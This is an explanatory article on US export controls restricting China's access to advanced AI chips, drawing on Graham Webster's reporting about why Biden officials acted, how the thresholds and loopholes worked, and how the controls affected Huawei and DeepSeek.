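# Graham Webster on US Chip Export Controls Against China

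## Who Graham Webster is and how the controls work

Graham Webster is a research scholar at Stanford University who writes about Chinese technology policy and relations between the United States and China. In August 2025 he published a long article in WIRED about the Biden administration's decision on 7 October 2022 to cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The administration used export controls, which are government rules that ban sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence to do so. Webster interviewed more than ten former officials and experts to find out why the administration made this decision.

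Graham Webster began as a journalist in Beijing, covering the Chinese internet for CNET News, according to Stanford CISAC's *Graham Webster*, a staff profile from the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation. From 2012 to 2017 he worked at Yale Law School, where he was responsible for "Track II" dialogues, unofficial meetings between Americans and Chinese. He then co-founded the DigiChina Project at New America, a Washington think tank, and took it to Stanford in 2019. DigiChina translates and explains Chinese laws, regulations and policy documents so that English-language debate can rest on primary sources, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. Tech Policy Press' *Graham Webster* lists his newsletter, "Here It Comes", among his current work. His background is in journalism, Chinese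 policy and diplomacy rather than chip engineering. The WIRED article is reporting, and much of it relays what former officials told him rather than his own conclusions.

### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip export controls. Before October 2022 its main instrument against Chinese technology firms was the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that can receive US goods and technology only with a licence. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation without a court verdict if it has reasonable cause to believe that the organisation acts, or may come to act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS then publishes the organisation's name, the items that need a licence and the policy for judging applications. The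 strictest common policy is a "presumption of denial", under which officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it.

Getting off the list is harder than getting on it because the committee can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. The Wire China (2025) describes a Singaporean company that was "in limbo" and struggling to buy American products, so its lawyer, Doug Jacobson, had to lobby senior Commerce officials at the start of Donald Trump's first presidency.

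A listing binds foreign sellers as well as American ones. When BIS listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on 16 May 2019, the law firm Miller & Chevalier told its clients in *U.S. Adds Huawei and Its Affiliates to the Entity List* that the ban covered US goods and also foreign-made goods in which controlled US content exceeded a minimum share, generally 25 per cent. A Korean device worth $100 would need a licence if it contained $30 of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $20.

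The 25 per cent test left a large gap for chips. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed processors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made them. A finished chip from Taiwan might contain no American parts, so the test did not cover it, even though HiSilicon depended on American software to design it and TSMC depended on American machines to make it.

The foreign direct product rule relies on that dependence. It extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software, even if the goods contain no US parts. BIS rewrote the rule for Huawei in May 2020. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the new version covered items such as chip designs that Huawei and its listed affiliates produced with certain controlled US software and technology. It also covered chips that foreign factories made to those designs on certain US equipment. Factories could still deliver what they had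 begun producing before 15 May, provided it shipped before 14 September 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei when that period ended. The May version still allowed Huawei, in principle, to buy chips that other companies had designed, but BIS widened the rule again in August 2020 to cover those too.

Webster wrote about the first of these steps as it happened, in an article of 18 May 2019 carried by the political science site Good Authority. He explained the presumption of denial and compared the listing with the case of ZTE, a smaller Chinese telecoms firm. Similar measures had led ZTE to announce a halt to its main business in 2018, until President Trump reversed them. Webster thought Huawei might withstand the shock better, since it had reportedly stockpiled some crucial components for several months to a year and had HiSilicon to design its own chips. He also considered the cost to American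 firms such as NeoPhotonics, an optical components company that earned 47 per cent of its revenue from Huawei. He predicted that however generous BIS was with licences, the uncertainty alone would push Huawei and other Chinese companies to look for suppliers at home or in places American bans did not reach. No comparable article by him could be found from the time of the other two listings he discusses in WIRED.

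One of those is Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed maker of memory chips. BIS put it on the Entity List in October 2018, and days later the Justice Department announced an indictment accusing it of conspiring to steal trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron. The listing took effect at once, and American equipment suppliers withdrew from Jinhua's factory. The prosecution took more than five years and ended in February 2024, when a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted the company for lack of evidence. BIS had not needed a conviction, because its stated ground for the listing was that Jinhua's output threatened the survival of American firms that supply chips for military systems.

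The other is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which BIS listed in December 2020, citing ties to the Chinese military that the company denied. BIS set a presumption of denial for licence applications covering items needed only to make chips of the 10-nanometre generation or better (a smaller number means a more advanced chip) and promised to judge other applications case by case.

Webster judges that these moves were ordinary for two countries whose relations were getting worse, and that nobody needed a vision of advanced AI to make them. The record from the time mostly supports him. The government notice on Huawei cited an indictment over sanctions on Iran, and Webster's 2019 article covers 5G networks, trade talks and supply chains but doesn't mention AI. In August 2020 DigiChina published *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, a survey of such measures by four other writers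 (Luo, Sacks and colleagues, 2020). Its part on US export controls lists Huawei, abuses against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, the Chinese military's use of civilian technology, and the new security law in Hong Kong. The survey describes a piecemeal process in which officials often pursued a specific concern and separated the two economies as a side effect.

"Ordinary" describes the motives better than the methods, though. In 2019 Webster wrote that the gloves were coming off against Huawei and that the fallout could be catastrophic for many of its products. Rewriting the foreign direct product rule to stop a Taiwanese factory from serving one Chinese customer was a new use of American power. With SMIC, BIS had begun to restrict exports by level of technology, as it would for all of China two years later.

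### What the October 2022 controls covered

On 1 September 2022, news emerged that the US government had restricted sales to China of high-end AI chips by the American designers Nvidia and AMD. This partial disclosure caused confusion and drew criticism, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The full rules followed on 7 October. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, opens with BIS's explanation that the rules were meant to restrict China's "ability to obtain advanced computing chips", to develop and maintain supercomputers, and to manufacture advanced semiconductors.

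The new rules applied to a class of goods going to China rather than to buyers named on the Entity List, so an unlisted Chinese university or internet company now needed a licence too. The law firm Perkins Coie divides the rules into two sets. The first covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and supercomputers, and used new foreign direct product rules to cover such items made in foreign factories. The second covered chipmaking equipment and the factories that use it.

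For the factories, BIS fixed thresholds by type of chip. A Chinese plant counted as advanced if it made:

- logic chips (processors) of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those generations
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

Supplying such a plant required a licence even for items that were not otherwise controlled. Alston & Bird (2022), another law firm, lists a presumption of denial among the main features of the new licensing policy. Among factories, this presumption applied to Chinese-owned plants, while BIS promised case-by-case review for plants in China owned by companies from the US or friendly countries.

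The rules also barred "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and companies, from supporting the "development or production" of advanced chips at Chinese factories without a licence. Gordon (2022) reported in *Fortune* that this could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives at Chinese technology firms and might make some choose between their citizenship and their job. The restriction covered help that controls on goods miss. An American engineer who tunes a Japanese machine in Shanghai exports nothing from the United States, but the factory may not be able to run the machine well without the engineer's help.

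### Chips built to fit the limits

Under the October 2022 controls, an AI chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly pass results to one another.

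Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for AI work at the time, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992, which is above the limit. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the limit. The chip met both conditions, so Nvidia could not sell it to China without a licence.

Nvidia then produced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing score as the A100, 4,992, but Nvidia had cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. This exempted the A800, because the controls covered only chips that met both parts of the test. A Chinese laboratory could lawfully buy a chip that calculated as fast as the A100 and was weaker only when many chips had to work together. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* classifies the A800 as "legal circumvention", along with the H800, a similar variant of the newer H100.

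BIS rewrote the test in October 2023. Bauerle Danzman, Ezell and colleagues (2023), in *In Brief*, describe the new limits as aimed most acutely at China's ability to build advanced weapons systems. BIS dropped the link speed altogether. A processing score of 4,800 now sufficed by itself, which caught the A800. To stop buyers from simply using more chips of a smaller kind, BIS added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip below 4,800 still fell under the controls in any of these cases:

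- a score of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6
- a score of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2

(For chips in the lower bands BIS allowed some sales after advance notice, and reserved the strictest treatment for those scoring 4,800 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92.)

The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, falls just below these thresholds. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 cutoff for the first case. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, too low for the second case.

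| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free |

The H20 has less than half the A100's processing score, but its links are 50% faster and its memory is larger and about twice as fast. The October 2023 test did not measure links or memory, though both matter a lot for running a finished model, when a chip often spends more time fetching data than calculating. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the H20 stayed on sale in China until the Trump administration banned it in April 2025, then reversed the ban months later.

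Webster is referring to this sequence when he writes that officials were closing what they perceived as loopholes. The word "perceived" leaves room for another view, since Nvidia broke no rule with the A800. BIS had published a number and the company had built a chip below it, as companies normally do with a technical limit. But Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line so that China could do AI with it, "I'm going to control it the very next day." To her, the real limit was what the chip enabled, and the number was only a stand-in for it. A supplier can check a chip against a number in advance, but not against an official's later view of what the chip makes possible.

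The same revision widened the controls geographically. The 2022 rules had mainly targeted organisations inside China, as CSIS notes, so a Chinese company might still have been able to buy chips through its foreign subsidiaries. From October 2023, a company headquartered in China needed a licence for the controlled chips wherever it took delivery, and BIS extended licence requirements to more than forty other countries through which chips might pass. BIS also added two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, to the Entity List, which made it harder for them to have their designs manufactured abroad.

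The update of 2 December 2024 extended the controls further up the supply chain. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* counts eight major actions in it and calls the package a bombshell. The first was a country-wide control on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI chip and supply it with data. China's chip designers needed this memory for their own products and bought it largely from South Korean firms. BIS also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the controls.

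The same package added 140 names, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. They included toolmakers such as Naura and Piotech, investment companies, and chip factories linked to Huawei. For a small group of listed organisations involved in advanced chipmaking, BIS added a new foreign direct product rule and removed the 25 per cent allowance for equipment containing American chips. A foreign-made machine sold to these organisations could now need a licence if it contained a single American chip, unless it came from a country BIS had exempted, such as Japan or the Netherlands.

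## Why Washington acted, in Webster's account

BIS justified the October 2022 controls on military and human rights grounds in a press release quoted in Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). The agency warned that advanced chips helped China "to produce advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction" and to make faster and more accurate military decisions. In his August 2025 WIRED article, Webster writes that these grounds were "obviously never the whole story" and argues that beliefs about where AI was heading also drove the policy.

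In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes the central passage of Webster's account. Webster calls the policy a "high-stakes bet" that the United States could hold China back and that doing so would be worth the lost exports and the damage to relations. Several people who served in the administration told him that key officials believed AI was approaching one or more inflection points that could give a country major military and economic advantages. Some thought the world might be close to AI that could improve itself, or to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across intellectual tasks.

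In Webster's account, BIS openly named military uses of AI but left out the belief that leadership in AI as a whole might be decisive, regardless of what weapons it produced. Webster does not call the military grounds a pretext. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Donald Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, goes much further. He told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the real aim was economic competition. But Ball did not serve under Biden, so this is an outsider's reading of the policy.

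### From think-tank papers to the White House

Webster traces the idea to 2020 papers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown. One of them, Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, divided AI into data, algorithms and computing power. A government has a better chance of withholding advanced chips than data or algorithms, which cross borders easily, because chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers.

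In another paper, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn proposed controls on chipmaking equipment to prevent China from building its own advanced factories. China would then have to keep buying chips from the United States and its partners, and Washington could later threaten to stop those sales.

Several people behind this work entered government in 2021. Jason Matheny, CSET's director, took a senior technology post spanning the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra, who had also written for CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology. Buchanan and Khan joined the administration too, as did Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. McGuire told The Wire China that the group had recognised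 a "chokepoint" in the chip supply chain, and that the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei had shown how to use it.

Once the team was in government, the plan changed from keeping China dependent on American chips to denying it the best ones. The Wire China's chronology fits Webster's account here. The team's first instructions came before Biden took office and concerned chipmaking equipment, and the ban on AI chips came later as an extension. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced the new goal on 16 September 2022. He said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

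Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia explain the reasoning in a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. If last generation's chip is half as fast, twice as many will supply roughly the same compute but cost more and use more electricity. Officials expected China to accept the extra expense and power use, so keeping it a fixed two generations behind would protect little. A fixed performance limit widens the gap over time, because the best American chips keep improving while the best chip China may buy does not. Gregory Allen of CSIS noticed this within days of the announcement and took it as a sign that the administration believed "the hype about the transformative potential of AI".

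### What the officials had in mind

Some of Webster's sources were worried about AGI, others about specific dangers from AI, and others about hypersonic missiles, which engineers design with the help of supercomputers. These concerns could support the same rule for different reasons. An official worried about missiles needs to believe only that the chips help design them, while one worried about AGI must also believe that AGI is possible, that it may come soon and that building it first gives a lasting advantage.

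Farrell adds his own "surmise" to Webster's account. He thinks the last group mattered most, because belief in self-improving AI was the most crucial support for the bet. On this view, if the United States built such AI first, it could accept losing its hold over China's chip supply, because the inventions that followed would far outweigh the loss. That would explain why Washington used its leverage even though doing so meant giving it up. Farrell is inferring motive, however, and Webster's interviews do not rank the motives this way.

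Chivvis and Hsia's account of the final decision also counts against explaining the controls by AGI alone. They write that Biden sided with the NSC because he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives, which is close to the official justification. Webster's evidence is mainly about the people who designed the policy, and their reasons may have differed from Biden's.

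Little of the article is Webster's own opinion, but the words "gamble" and "bet" are his, as is the remark that some of the fears sound "vague or far out". He gave his view more fully that same month in an interview with Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix, 2025). He said he was "agnostic" about whether a massive inflection point was coming, and called the idea "a big bet". He accepted that armed forces would exploit one if it came, and thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to want it to happen at home. "Policymakers have to make bets," he said, so when he calls the controls a gamble, he is not necessarily condemning them.

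### The case for the controls and its critics

The officials' argument started from scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers add data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and computing power. According to Chivvis and Hsia, the NSC team assumed an exponential relationship between computing power and capability, so that a small intervention at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cites the historian Chris Miller, who calls the NSC's conclusion that chips would drive AI progress "the real cause" of the 2022 controls.

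The research supports a weaker claim than "exponential". In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would then have an error about 12 per cent higher, since 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12. The formula cannot show how much that gap matters, because it measures how well a model predicts text, not what it can do. A country short of chips can also look for more efficient methods. Farrell raised this possibility in Programmable Mutter's *America's Plan to Control Global AI*, after the Chinese company DeepSeek reported results close to those of leading American models without the most advanced chips. Chhabra draws the opposite lesson in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, arguing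 that China has the engineers, electricity and capital, so "it's just about the hardware", at least "for this window".

The officials also needed the idea that a lead in AI may compound, because compute alone does not explain why a lead of a few years should matter so much. If AI can do AI research, the country with the best system improves it fastest and the gap widens. The lead brings only a temporary benefit if progress is slow or rivals can easily copy it.

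Brookings bases its case for looser controls on this point. A blockade might make sense if superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) were close and only American chips could produce it. Brookings argued in February 2026 that scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", and that strict controls therefore shut American firms out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and left it to Chinese suppliers. A month earlier in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman had framed the choice in much the same way, asking whether progress would accelerate or plateau. They thought superintelligence would be hard to imitate, and favoured tightening controls "to the limits of enforceability".

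The claim of a plateau did not last the year. By November, AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and people were now debating how soon AI would take over AI research. Webster has no known published view on that question.

Fast progress makes the officials' fear more plausible, but a national lead still might not last or benefit the country that holds it. Webster told Hendrix it is an "insane assumption" that such a system would stay under its developers' control. He also rejected the idea that an AI is democratic because an American company built it. He suggested that if no winner-takes-all moment arrives, China might gain from having been unable to join the race to build the largest computing centres, since it would have put its money into more productive uses.

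It is also unclear how hard China was racing towards AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. Webster told Transformer that AGI is "a heroic narrative" in the United States, and that he does not see such a "messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. But he had earlier told Hendrix that the head of DeepSeek does want to build what Webster calls the "Everything Machine". A single determined company with enough chips might justify the officials' fear.

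Their plan also depended on the United States and its allies controlling the supply, which looked secure in 2022. CSIS cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, and American firms also dominated chip design software and many kinds of chipmaking equipment. Allen accepted that a ban on Nvidia's chips alone would hand its revenue to Chinese competitors and help them catch up. He thought the October rules avoided this problem because they also withheld the software and machines those competitors would need.

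The Treasury Department did not think the United States could control the supply for long. Its officials told Chivvis and Hsia that China would probably catch up anyway, and that a China using American technology would be easier to bargain with. The Cold War offers some support for their doubts. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the system through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, Lind and Mastanduno conclude that lists of restricted technologies grow over time, which weakens enforcement and tempts members to defect. They also conclude that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The NSC team, however, relied on research by CSET and the AI commission suggesting that China would find it very hard to build the most advanced machines itself. Both sides could be right, because a barrier that fails after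 fifteen years is of little use in a long rivalry but might be enough if the next five years are decisive for AI.

That is why the officials thought waiting was riskier than acting. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and they wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it, according to The Wire China. A government cannot recall chips that have already been delivered. It can lift a ban, but by then Chinese buyers will have learned not to rely on American suppliers. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan later argued that leadership in compute gives the United States "time, not safety", and that the advantage disappears unless the country also builds power supply, enforces the rules and uses AI in government.

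### Broad or targeted controls

Nearly everyone in the administration accepted some controls, but they disagreed about how far to go. According to Chivvis and Hsia, the NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments favored stricter controls than Treasury, Commerce and the US Trade Representative did. Chhabra brought the departments together, and several former officials who spoke to The Wire China considered him a key architect of the policy. A former Commerce official said the team took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

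Experience with narrower measures strengthened the argument for a country-wide rule. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, the university kept building leading supercomputers with the banned Intel chips, which it obtained through shell companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, made it even harder to separate military buyers from civilian ones. Allen concluded that only ending all sales could keep the chips from the military. This meant that Chinese companies and universities with no military purpose also lost access.

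Biden's instructions could support either camp. Former officials recall him telling the team to "use a scalpel" on the chip controls, but also to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. Sullivan's slogan, a "small yard" with a "high fence", described strict protection for a few technologies but did not specify how few. A former senior official told Chivvis and Hsia that it meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration".

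Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, shared much of Treasury's outlook, but her position is hard to classify. During the 2023 revision, her department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to one person who spoke to The Wire China, and the other three agencies and the White House refused. But she supported extending the controls to more countries, and by the end of that year she was threatening to control any chip redesigned to fit under the limits. In December 2024, when BIS issued another large package, she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Alan Estevez, whom she had chosen to run BIS, saw its task as slowing China down while other programmes helped the United States to "run faster". On that view, controls can gain time but cannot win the competition alone, which is compatible with both Raimondo's support for controls and her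 doubt that the United States could hold China back.

### How reliable the interviews are

Webster's account depends on what people remembered, or chose to say, almost three years after the decision. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the controls, and made AGI a common subject in Washington. Transformer reports that concern about AGI grew among key members of the administration after ChatGPT's release. Former officials may therefore have described their thinking in 2022 in terms they picked up later. They also have a reputation to protect, since the policy looks better if it anticipated the AI boom. Some have a professional interest as well. Chhabra later joined Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for tighter controls.

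Part of the thesis avoids this problem because it rests on documents and dates from before ChatGPT. CSET published its papers in 2020, and the AI commission recommended export controls on China in 2021. Chivvis and Hsia report that the NSC's most senior committee approved an internal technology strategy in the summer of 2021 and that a first plan for the controls was ready late that year. The Wire China reports that Biden had approved them by early 2022. China's military exercises after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 affected the timing, since one official said they "enabled us to pull the trigger", but the plan already existed by then. This record shows that officials wanted a lead in AI and saw compute as the way to keep it. It is much weaker evidence that they expected AGI or self-improving systems, a claim for which Webster relies mainly on later testimony.

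The two other investigations differ on the role of AGI. Chivvis and Hsia write that Biden officials saw technology restrictions as essential to winning "the race to artificial general intelligence". The Wire China, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden and two Trump administrations, tells much the same story of CSET, Chhabra and Sullivan but gives AGI no role. The officials in its account speak of American leadership in AI and its value to national security.

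The three accounts are also not fully independent. Many of The Wire China's sources are anonymous, as are some of Webster's, so the same few people may have spoken to all three. Chivvis and Hsia thank Sullivan, Chhabra and McGuire in their acknowledgements, along with Wally Adeyemo, the deputy treasury secretary who argued against the NSC's approach. They do not thank Raimondo or Estevez, and Raimondo did not respond to The Wire China. The people who designed the controls have explained their reasoning at length, but Commerce's case for a narrower policy comes largely from other people's accounts. Chivvis and Hsia warn of "perhaps self-aggrandizements" in what their interviewees told them.

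## What the controls did to Chinese AI

In his WIRED article, *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, Webster writes that the October 2022 controls affected research in every industry and scientific field that relied on heavy machine-learning computation. He writes that the policy "could undermine China" in curing disease and modelling climate change as well as in weapons. He is describing potential harm, and he names no medical or climate project that had to stop. He told Hendrix that when he visited the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the national weather forecasting authority had a booth about its plans for AI.

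Webster writes that experts believed that China might still build an independent chip industry and that cutting the country off could push companies around the world to set up supply chains without American parts. He also quotes Raimondo's description of export controls as "speed bumps" for China.

After Shanghai, Webster told Hendrix that Chinese laboratories were producing "very powerful models", naming DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot, and that people there felt China was "not so far behind". He also said that Chinese companies "just can't compete" with the scale of American spending on computing centres. He did not say whether DeepSeek's success counted for or against the controls, and he has no known published judgement on Huawei's chips.

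### The shortage of compute

The case that the controls work starts with chip production. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Epoch uses each chip's processing score to convert both totals into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Huawei's total is about 880,000 and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei's chips would provide just under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the figure reaches only 6 per cent.

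Huawei doesn't publish its output, so Epoch infers it from the supply of memory, the scarcest component:

- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in volume
- 430,000 with high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled from Samsung or that smugglers brought in during 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with more recently smuggled high-bandwidth memory

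About a third of the total therefore depends on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer buy openly, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Chris McGuire, who helped design the controls and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result a year earlier. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he combined the two companies' published plans with estimates of how many chips each could make. In his main case, Huawei made 400,000 chips in 2025. Even in an "aggressive" case of 800,000, double the highest public estimate, he found that Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's compute that year and 2 per cent by 2027.

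Epoch now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, the number McGuire had thought aggressive. That was far more than most analysts expected, and was possible partly because Huawei had hoarded and smuggled so many foreign components. Its share stayed small because Nvidia was also making more chips and better ones. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a third estimate, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the American total of 6.89 million.

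McGuire and Feith both argue for strict controls, but their figures are in line with Epoch's. All these figures compare the chips on paper, and Epoch thinks Huawei does worse in practice because its software is less mature, though Huawei can partly compensate by joining 384 chips into one system. Huawei compares better when price is included. If its best chip costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it provides about as much memory speed per dollar as a B300.

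Export controls contribute to this shortage in two ways. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC does. The December 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory then limited how many processors Huawei could turn into finished AI chips. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. Huawei's best chip that year used two dies, which explains only part of the difference.

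Chinese developers also say they are short of chips. Feith lists public complaints from leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. Executives can have other reasons to complain, such as explaining a late product. McGuire cites stronger evidence from DeepSeek, which acknowledged the problem in a technical paper published with its V3.2 model in December 2025.

### Chinese substitutes

Critics of the controls point to how fast Chinese suppliers are growing. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to the newsletter AI Central. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have placed bulk orders. Bernstein Research forecasts that Huawei will take half of China's AI chip market while Nvidia's share falls from 39 to 8 per cent, according to ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026). Nvidia had an estimated 95 per cent of the market when the controls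 began.

The money goes to chip factories as well as designers. DW reports that SMIC had record revenue of $9.3 billion and that high demand pushed Hua Hong, mainland China's second-largest contract chipmaker, to 106 per cent of capacity. The state has put more than $200 billion into building a self-sufficient chip industry, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). One person NPR interviewed said the friction with the United States was good for Chinese chipmakers.

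Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, relays a report that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* similarly concludes that the controls have made limited progress towards constraining China's AI and high-end chips, but have "clearly accelerated" a drive for self-reliance that Beijing had begun long before.

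Before the controls, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy inferior Huawei chips and rewrite their software to suit them. They had to do so once they could not count on Nvidia. This gave Huawei revenue, as well as customers who built tools for its chips and found their faults.

Sales figures are weak evidence of whether China has enough compute, however, because Huawei can win half of a market when its main competitor has had to leave. According to AI Central, prices of Ascend chips rose by about 20 per cent after the bulk orders, as one would expect in a shortage. Memory offers better evidence of substitution. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9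 times over the same period. Epoch predicts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

The two cases are compatible if they apply to different years. Allen argued in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that controls can slow China but not stop it.

### DeepSeek as the test case

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for about $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts V3 at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Ball (2025) called it the first to publicly match OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. Technology shares plunged, and many people concluded that the controls had failed.

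The $5.6 million is for V3, not R1, and it covers only the final training run. Allen testified to Congress that DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time and priced each hour at $2, which gives $5.576 million. The figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, so it is useful for comparing models but is not the cost of developing one.

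Nvidia could legally sell the H800, which had slowed links, to China until October 2023. RAND adds that DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s, which Chinese companies could buy freely until the autumn of 2022. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, argue that real restrictions on AI chips only started in October 2023, so it was premature to call them ineffective little more than a year later. On this view, V3 is evidence of a gap in the first rules that BIS had since closed.

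Opponents of broad controls cite the same model because it needed so little compute. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity has led Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently, so the controls may be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how critics used R1, which came close to o1 at a fraction of the compute cost, to challenge the officials' belief that compute decides who leads in AI.

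Brookings's argument has some merit, since slow links between chips gave DeepSeek a particular reason to reduce the traffic between them. But any company that pays for computing time wants to use less of it, with or without export controls. An American laboratory with more chips can also adopt DeepSeek's published techniques and use the compute it saves to train a larger model or run more experiments. Efficiency therefore reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, but having more compute remains an advantage.

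Ball rejects the military justification for the controls, but he concluded that DeepSeek's breakthrough did not invalidate them. RAND recounts that DeepSeek's founder complained about the chip embargo, which he would have had little reason to do if his company had made advanced chips unnecessary.

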